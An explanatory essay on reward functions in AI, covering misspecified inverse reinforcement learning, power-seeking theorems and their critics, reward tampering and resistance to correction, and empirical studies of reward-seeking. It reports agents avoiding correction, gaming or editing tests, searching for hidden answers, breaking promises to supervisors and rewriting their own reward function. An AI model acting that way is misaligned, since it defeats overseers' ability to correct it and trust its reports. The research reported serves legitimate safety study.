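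They tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. Two demonstrators had the same reward, but the wind blew in a different direction for each. The learner then used its inferred reward under a third wind direction, and in a grid without wind where the effects of the actions had been swapped. In both tests, the reward transferred better when the demonstrators' winds had been stronger, and so more different from each other.

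A reward inferred from only one demonstrator should still work approximately if the new environment is close enough to the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound for this case. The possible loss grows with the difference between the two environments, so a slightly stronger gust is less of a concern than a new fence.

### When the learner misunderstands the demonstrator

All these methods need a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on its reward. Skalse and Abate argue that this model will always be partly wrong for people, because building a correct one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. For example, most methods assume that the demonstrator has a fixed discount factor and is indifferent to risk, but experiments suggest that neither is true of people.

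A learner that assumes too low a discount factor can overestimate how much a demonstrator wants to avoid the flowers. Suppose the demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1.8 for stepping onto the flowers, so it takes the gravel. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 calculates that the short route would return 5 without a penalty and the gravel route only 1.25. It infers that the penalty must be at least 3.75, and chooses 4. The gardener then makes the gravel route two moves longer, so that it returns 5.90 at γ = 0.9. The demonstrator would now cross the flowers, for a return of 7.2. A robot with γ = 0.9 and the inferred penalty would get only 5 for crossing, so it takes the gravel.

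A learner can also infer the wrong rewards if it doesn't account for a limit on the demonstrator's behaviour. In their earlier work on constraints, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions that have rewards of 0 and 2. With λ = 1, the demonstrator would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits it to 75%. A learner that ignores the rule infers from the three-to-one ratio of choices that the rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2. If the rule no longer applies, an agent that uses the inferred rewards still chooses the better action only 75% of the time.

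Researchers have also tried to learn the model of behaviour from data. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner that infers the model and the reward together, and prefers the simplest combination, will always have some useless solutions to choose from. More accurate models do help, as in experiments Skalse and Abate cite where a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a less wrong one led to smaller errors.

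### Mistaking means for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or dislike it but want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learners that confuse these two motives because they treat a state's value, which includes the rewards expected to follow it, as its reward.

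This can easily happen when a reward function is trained on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, as is common. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it, but they may also consider where a clip ends and what is likely to come next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

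In the garden, a person would rate a step into the Flowerbed or Gravel 3 at 9, because it leads to a reward of 10 one move later, and a step into Goal at 10. A robot that uses these ratings as rewards gets 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for crossing the flowers to Goal. If it stays in the Flowerbed and keeps bumping against the edge, it gets 9 every time, for a discounted total of 90. It leaves for Goal only if the learner happens to subtract more than about 8.9 from every reward, and comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine that constant.

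Even slight confusion can be enough. The main example of Marklund and colleagues has three states, with a true reward of 0 in the *common* state, −1 in the *instrumental* state and a large number M in the *terminal* state. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal state, which leads back to the common state.

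With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the terminal state, and its average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 to the instrumental state, staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

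The problem arises in this environment because the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and can remain in a state that is valuable only because of what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this example, but they expect the same problem wherever both features occur. They cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward function, learned from human feedback, gave a high reward for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

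Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for increasingly long periods. A reward function learned from their sessions might reward the short exercises for their own sake. Curing the patient would end the sessions, so an AI trained on this reward function could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

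## State rewards, action histories and the incentive to gain power

Some states are useful for almost any goal. For example, a robot can go to many different places only while it is on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments, the best policies for most state-based rewards keep the agent's options open and avoid shutdown. This tendency disappears if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history of actions.

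### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose an agent makes two choices, first "off" or "on", then "left" or "right". After "off", it is in a state called Off and the second choice has no effect. After "on", "left" leads to state A and "right" leads to state B. The agent then stays where it is forever. It maximises its average reward per step, so the rewards from the first two steps don't matter.

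If the rewards for Off, A and B are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so "On" is best with probability 2/3.

Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" doesn't need random draws. They take any reward function and list every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, which they call its *orbit*. An action is best for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it over the alternative as the other way round. Here is the orbit for rewards of 10, 5 and 0, leaving out the states that the agent only passes through:

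| Off | A | B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | on |

Whenever Off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's or B's makes "on" best. Each rearrangement that makes "off" best therefore corresponds to two that make "on" best.

The general theorem uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the agent has no other way into either set of states. Then the first action is best for most reward functions at any discount factor. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that the best policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay forever. Shutdown is usually such a state, and the agent cannot leave it, so these policies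 tend to avoid it altogether.

In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score. In an appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million state-based reward functions makes immediate death the best choice.

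Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent can do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. The state after "on" has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two draws is 2/3 on average.

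An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach all three final states. The other leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two. The first action is still best with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the third final state has the highest reward.

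### Rewards on actions and rewards on histories

If the reward can depend on the whole sequence of choices, there are four sequences to reward: off-left, off-right, on-left and on-right. The second choice has no effect after "off", but the reward can still differ between left and right. If the four rewards are independent random draws, "on" is best with probability 1/2. Every orbit is also evenly split between rewards that favor "on" and rewards that favor "off", because swapping the rewards of the "off" sequences with those of the "on" sequences reverses the best first choice.

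An ordinary state-action reward doesn't have this effect. If the agent stays in its final state and chooses left or right at every step, its best policy is to repeat whichever action has the higher reward there. Off has two such rewards and A and B have four between them, so "on" is again best with probability 4/6, or 2/3.

| Reward depends on | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Probability that "on" is best |
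|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Final state and action repeated there | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Whole sequence of choices | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

So a reward can depend on actions without removing the incentive to keep options open. The incentive disappears when the reward can distinguish every sequence of actions, including those that make no difference to the world. Even a state-action reward can do this in a very short task. If the episode ended right after the second choice, the reward for that choice could differ for each of the four sequences, and the probability would be 1/2.

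An agent that maximises only its immediate reward may tend to give up its options. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate state-action reward, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour another action as favour "down". If "down" were the only action that kept the player alive, this agent would usually die, while an agent that maximised a reward on final outcomes would usually go down.

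### The pixel-flipping example

Alexander Turner, the first author of the 2019 paper, later compared rewards on states with utilities on two kinds of history. In his example, an agent sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can still change the image.

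With four pixels, the agent has 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, ways to continue after its first move. Each produces a different sequence of images if the agent is alive, but they all produce the same sequence if it has died.

| Utility depends on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Share of rearrangements that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of observations | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
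| Final state | 1 | 16, by Turner's count | 16/17 |
| History of actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

(The state-based share should be 8/9. Each move flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the 16 patterns are possible on the last step.)

For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, there would be 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories after pixel 2. State-based rewards give a weaker incentive to gain power because the agent's average reward depends only on the image where it ends up, and many histories end in the same image.

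In the last row, the utility can rank one sequence of useless moves above another, so a dead agent has as many possibilities as a living one. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a typical utility of this kind would look like random twitching. A tiny fraction of these utilities ignore actions and do favour survival.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that a rational agent maximises expected utility, because otherwise it would choose a strategy when another is never worse and sometimes certain to be better. Some people have inferred from this that advanced AI will pursue goals in the world. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) objects to this step. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. This is true even for a robot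 that constantly twitches, or for a garden robot that bumps against the edge in Start forever.

We therefore can't predict anything from the fact that an agent maximises utility without assuming something about what the utility depends on. People often assume that it depends on states of the world, but coherence arguments don't imply this. Shah doubts that even this assumption is enough unless the states are coarse and include only features that people care about. A very detailed state might record everything the agent has done, and a utility function on such states could reward any behaviour, just as one on histories can.

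Shah's construction shows that some utility function on histories favours twitching, and Turner's count shows that utility functions on action histories have no overall tendency to favour survival. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion and argues that there is still a pressure towards pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Both can be right, since a pressure can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making it logically necessary.

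### How the choice of states changes the count

The theorems' results depend on the number of states, and so on how finely the modeller divides them. If Off were five states and the agent could choose which one to stay in, "off" would be best with probability 5/7. One could similarly model Pac-Man's death as a huge number of states and conclude that dying is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner answered that the observer doesn't choose the states. Once designers have decided what information the agent receives and how it acts, the environment determines the rest of the model. This settles the question for existing systems, but anyone analyzing a future system still has to guess which encoding its designers will choose.

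A critic also proposed adding a complete log of the agent's actions to the state. The log doesn't affect what the agent can do, but it makes each sequence of actions lead to a different state. If rewards on these larger states are unrestricted, the incentive to keep options open disappears. Turner accepted this but replied that people usually want rewards that don't depend on the log, and those rewards still favour survival. The log would also have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed, which an ordinary security camera couldn't do.

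In practice, designers often base rewards on a few features, such as how much iron a player has collected. The relevant rearrangements then swap the weights on those features. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", half the rearrangements favour each. If the designer only considers negative weights on resources, no rearrangement of them rewards collecting more. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing which reward functions are plausible, as well as how many there are.

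### Applying the theorems to trained agents

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his discussion of the pixel example. He still considered the discussion's technical claims correct but called it practically irrelevant to aligning AI, because real policies aren't optimal. In his view, a reward function also mainly changes a network during training and isn't the trained agent's goal.

His paper with Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, and considered any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from "off" to "on" if some fixed rearrangement of the setting turns every choice of "off" into a choice of "on". If n rearrangements do this and always produce different settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to "on" as to "off". The result applies to perfect maximisers and some agents that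 learn by trial and error, but not to a procedure that always chooses "off".

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are usually easier to retarget. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere had no effect. An algorithm that explores more might stay for a key in the first room if the key is worth more than a sword a few rooms away. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore suspect that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power. They name exceptions, including agents aligned with human interests and agents that can be retargeted only over actions, not outcomes.

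Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether training would rule out the dangerous goals. They assume the agent learns a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Such a function can assign any rewards to states that never came up in training. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour.

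They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If it can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favour continuing. With three such states, at least three quarters do. They assume that the agent picks its goal at random from the compatible ones, that γ is high and that the agent can't return to any state from training.

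It also assumes that no reward is negative. This matters a lot because the agent gets the shutdown state's reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and all rewards lie between −2 and −1. Shutting down gives a return of at least −2, while continuing forever gives at most −10, so shutting down is better under every rearrangement. This is the same effect as the gardener's bonus per move, with the sign reversed. Turner and colleagues avoid it in their own theorems by letting the agent collect the shutdown state's reward forever.

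### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's partial defence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the 2019 theorems don't support the conclusion that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One reason is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking control. An agent could want to keep its options open to help people or save whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that removing humans might also reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

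Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, presumably because they would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

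Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually has, regardless of what it would do if those values were rearranged. Suppose a person assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If the two values were swapped, the person would prefer robbery, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. He thinks a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training could similarly learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

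This objection also applies to the later theorems, which still rely on counting rearranged settings or drawing goals at random. Retargetability means that a different setting would change the agent's choice, but it doesn't measure how likely designers are to use that setting. Krakovna and Kramar restrict the goals to those that fit training, but the learning algorithm may be more likely to produce one of these goals than another that fits equally well.

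In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without assuming rewards that add up over time. He considers agents with random utilities on final outcomes, drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. If one choice allows every outcome that another does, and more, such an agent is more likely to take it. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then which option the agent is more likely to choose can depend on what kind of utilities it tends to have.

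Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two choices. The first lets it rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
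| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should take the first choice, and one that is hard to please should take the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of all such random agents. His results are more informative when an agent has a good chance of getting almost any outcome it wants. Most agents would want that chance unless it came with serious drawbacks or they already expected to do very well.

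Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions, such as one averse to seeking power. A strong enough aversion could outweigh any gain. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. In the off-and-on example, adding a random liking or dislike for the act of choosing "on" moves the probability from 2/3 toward 1/2, but never below it. A designer who deliberately trains an aversion into the agent could lower the probability much further.

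## In what sense an agent ought to maximise its reward

Suppose the gardener installs a test button in Gravel 1. Each press sends a reward of 10 to the robot's learning algorithm, whether or not the robot delivers anything. Her written rule still gives 10 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else. If the robot crosses the flowers, its return is 9. If it goes up to Gravel 1 and presses the button forever, the discounted rewards it receives add up to 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

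The gardener wants a delivery. Her rule also ranks crossing the flowers above pressing the button, scoring them 9 and 0, but the signal that reaches the robot is higher for pressing. The robot's own aim can differ from what the signal rewards. If she trained it before she installed the button, it has learned to go to Goal and may walk straight past the button.

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, distinguishes two ways in which designers fail to get what they want. In *specification gaming*, the reward function rewards behaviour the programmer didn't want, as in the boat race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent learns values that fit the reward during training but not in new situations. Pressing the button, unlike the boat's going back and forth, is *reward tampering*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019)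 defines as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward.

### Reward as the agent's goal

Textbooks usually treat reward as what the agent is trying to get. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, gives an argument for this view. Learning needs a criterion of success, and the agent can't learn that criterion through a process that already relies on it. A designer could add a second reward function that selects the first, but the second would then be fixed in advance.

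Sripada's example is an agent with a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to them. If it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. Sripada argues that experience doesn't correct a bad reward function the way evidence corrects a bad initial belief. An agent's values and policy change with experience, as beliefs do, but the reward function is like accuracy, the standard for judging whether one belief is better than another.

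If the goal is the reward signal, the robot ought to press the button, which seems absurd to many people. Hardly anyone would call the rats successful in the 1954 experiments that Everitt and colleagues recall, where the animals could stimulate their own brains through an electrode and kept doing so even when they needed food and sleep.

A defender can reply that the goal is the reward *function*, and that the signal only transmits the values the function assigns. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed agents that work this way. Such an agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. The garden robot would score pressing at 0 and cross the flowers.

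However, an agent like this may resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The designer wants a = 1 and b = −1, but the numbers start the wrong way round. If the agent visits the user's cell, the user corrects them. Two other cells switch a or b between 1 and −1 when the agent stands there. Everitt and colleagues work out the best behaviour for several kinds of agent:

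| Agent | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | sets a and b to 1, then collects diamonds and rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | avoids the user and the two switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and plans as if it will never change | doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds |
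| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The second agent avoids the user because a later version of itself, with corrected numbers, would remove the rocks it has collected. The third ignores this later change when it plans, so it has no reason to prevent the correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether correction or protection matters more to them. These results assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the second assumption fails, an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

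The agent can also tamper with what the reward function observes. If the garden robot tapes a picture of Goal over its camera, the gardener's rule gives it 10 for the picture, so scoring plans with the current rule doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's remedy of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. A robot that has taped up a picture can still know that it isn't at Goal. This works only if the reward function interprets the robot's beliefs correctly.

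### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about people. Whatever serves as reward in the brain should be simple enough to be innate, such as a response to sugar or pain, but it should also be what people ultimately try to achieve. Simple signals make poor ultimate goals, because science and love would then only be means to more signals. Sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, can't be the whole of the reward either, because people have to learn them, and learning already needs a target.

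His solution is to separate the two jobs. The mind tries to estimate and maximise a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, and reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to seeing how far away something is, where the signal from the eye is evidence about the distance and not the thing being estimated.

In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s,a,s′) of each move. After every move the agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on the move and on θ. It updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule and maximises expected basic value. If its model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its estimates converge to the true values. Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods to which Q-learning belongs, can also converge without any use of Bayes' rule. One sufficient condition, in a problem small enough for a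 table, is that

E[o | s,a,s′] = u_θ\*(s,a,s′),

where θ\* is the true parameter. The signal may be noisy, but it has to be right on average.

Suppose the garden robot is 95% sure that only deliveries have basic value, and thinks there is a 5% chance that each button press is also worth 10. Crossing the flowers is worth 9 in either case, and pressing forever is worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 on average, so it should cross. If it knows that the button always sends 10, pressing can't change these probabilities, because it would see the same signal in both cases. If it instead believes that a signal of 10 is ten times as likely after a valuable move as after a worthless one, a single press raises the 5% to about 34%, and it should then keep pressing.

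De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with its reward, because tampering would give it misleading evidence about its own target. This holds only for an agent that understands where the signal comes from. An ordinary Q-learning robot that tries the button learns a value of 100 for pressing it, because the signal there averages 10, even though the basic value is 0. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar case where the basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

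De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivating the agent, and denies that the view requires a real property of goodness for the agent to estimate. In his example, a man called Kurt optimises for holiness, and psychologists could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

Two earlier proposals apply the same idea to a designer's wishes. In *inverse reward design*, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, the robot treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose a rule that works well in the environments she had in mind, and infers which true rewards would make that a sensible choice. The gardener wrote her rule for a garden without a button. The rule would have worked equally well there whether she likes button presses or hates them, so the robot can't infer her view of them and, if it is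 cautious, would leave the button alone.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot learns about it from what the person does. According to Everitt and colleagues, such a robot can't tamper with its true objective, because that objective is a fact about the person and not a number in the robot's memory. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence the person's feedback is to make it more informative. This can still be harmful, since the robot might get more informative feedback by interrogating the person. The designer has to supply a model of how feedback relates to what people want, and the robot can't check this model against the true reward because it never observes that reward. If the model is wrong, the robot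 may dismiss a genuine correction.

### Reward as a cause of changes in the agent

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alexander Turner, 2022) questions whether trained agents aim at reward at all. It concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network to make actions more likely if higher reward tends to follow them. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The network is responding to trash and cans as the robot does this, and training strengthens those responses. Learning later that the button triggers its training gives the robot no particular reason to want the button pressed. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because pressing would train it to press again instead of collecting trash.

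A simplified calculation shows how much depends on what the agent already does. Say the garden robot is in Gravel 1 and chooses once between pressing forever, worth 100, and going on to Goal, worth 8.1. Its probability of pressing is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and training adjusts x. The gradient of its expected return with respect to x is

p(1 − p) × (100 − 8.1).

This is about 23 if p is ½, but only about 0.00009 if p is one in a million. So a robot that almost never presses gets almost no training towards pressing, even if the reward for pressing is large.

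Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. The guarantee therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of the button. Turner points out that if people learned this way, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Critics of the essay replied that training still selects for reward. If rewards ever fail to match deliveries during training, a robot that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will outscore one that tries to deliver, and training should gradually favour it. Turner had answered a version of this argument in the essay, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal, or reaching red objects if the goal is the only red one. Similarly, evolution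 selected for reproductive success, yet most people care mainly about other things. This answer is weaker when these things don't always accompany reward, which happens whenever a grader makes mistakes that the agent can find.

Other critics objected that reinforcement learning includes too many different algorithms for one claim to hold for all of them. An agent that plans by computing the reward of each plan seems to aim at reward. Byrnes notes, however, that many planning agents judge plans by learned values, which the actual reward corrects only after the agent has acted. He gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would reward taking it, but they judge the plan to be bad by their learned values. An alcoholic may even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change what the brain rewards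 to match those values.

Turner has since accepted that language models weaken part of his argument. They already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers agents that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them.

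If Turner is right about what reward does, the size of the signal gives the garden robot no reason to press the button. Whether it should press depends on what it has come to care about. A robot trained to deliver should avoid the button to protect its future deliveries, while one that already cares about reward should press it.

### Standards that come from training

A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning. Philosophers of biology commonly explain this by saying that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can give artificial systems standards in a similar way, and that some kinds of training give them goals.

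Butlin mainly contrasts two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to label images by comparing each of its labels with the correct one, and DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score. AlexNet's outputs in training had no effect on which image came next, but DQN's moves affected what it saw and could do later. DQN's learning algorithm also credited a high score to the earlier moves that made it possible. We can therefore explain DQN's moves by what they contribute to reward over a whole game. Butlin thinks this gives DQN a goal and makes it an agent, while AlexNet has only a function.

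A goal of this kind doesn't depend on whether the agent represents reward or wants it. The agent also keeps the goal after training ends, because its behaviour still results from what it learned. Butlin accepts, though many would not, that a perfect copy of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first, because it would have no history of learning. Likewise, a system trained only to copy DQN's moves would play the same games without having a goal.

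In the garden example, it is harder to say which goal the robot's history supports. In training, the robot's moves brought both deliveries and reward, so either could explain why it learned them. Butlin describes goals in terms of reward, and on that reading pressing the button serves the robot's goal even though it never did so in training. But he also says that learning processes have their own functions, which come from evolution or design, and the gardener built hers to produce deliveries. One could then say that the robot succeeds by pressing the button while the training system as a whole malfunctions.

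### Whether the "ought" is more than conditional

None of these arguments shows that a robot with no interest in reward ought to become interested in it. Sripada's agent ought to choose cheese only because it seeks cheese, and choosing grapes would be a mistake. Butlin uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of success, so both hearts and agents can have norms. A weak heart falls short of such a standard, but that doesn't give it a reason to pump harder.

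On the evidential view, a robot can collect the highest possible reward and be wrong about what matters. In that sense it ought not to press the button, even though pressing brings 90. This "ought" is conditional, because it assumes that the robot is estimating something other than the signal. De Font-Reaulx says it is a further question whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate.

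An unconditional obligation would have to come from somewhere else, such as the gardener's promise to the person waiting for the delivery, and it would fall on her. If Sripada is right, nobody could properly blame the robot, because an agent that can't knowingly act against its reward function, or revise it by learning, isn't morally responsible for what it does.

### What trained agents pursue

An agent can learn a goal other than its reward. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner during training, their agent learned to go to that corner. These agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them to pursue something that had only coincided with the reward in training.

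Language models can also behave well or badly for reasons the score doesn't show. One of the grids that Çağatan and Zhao adapted contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score penalises avoiding it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it. In another grid, some small models learned to walk into water. They had apparently mistaken it for the goal, and drowning quickly led to fewer step penalties than wandering.

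In a third grid, which allows tampering, the agent should water tomatoes but can also use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The visible reward depends on how the tomatoes look. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The models had no information about the goal or the rewards, so the gap between GPT-5-mini's two scores doesn't show that it was trying to inflate its visible reward.

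Coding models give stronger evidence that training teaches shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave them hard, unseen problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answers. Some looked for the fix in the project's history, and some searched the disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui argues that they learned this in training environments where answers did leak. The searching could be a habit that reward strengthened, as Turner's account would suggest, but a model that wanted a high score might also search in case it found an answer.

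To tell such motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders, the automatic processes that score their work. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one thing and users or the developer preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If a model cares about the grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently.

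They first trained three models to test this on, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In most tests the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to follow the grader's taste in code grew during training. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

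In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents, so most of the effect came from the other condition, where the model kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

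Training that rewarded cheating had a related effect. Redwood Research had trained two models with rewards for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The grader's influence on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

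This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader, though it comes mostly from short tasks, and only one production training run shows the trend over time. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The o3 models broke their promises in order to finish a task. There is less evidence of models behaving like the robot at the button, which gets its reward without doing the task. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that had learned to game easier tasks rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

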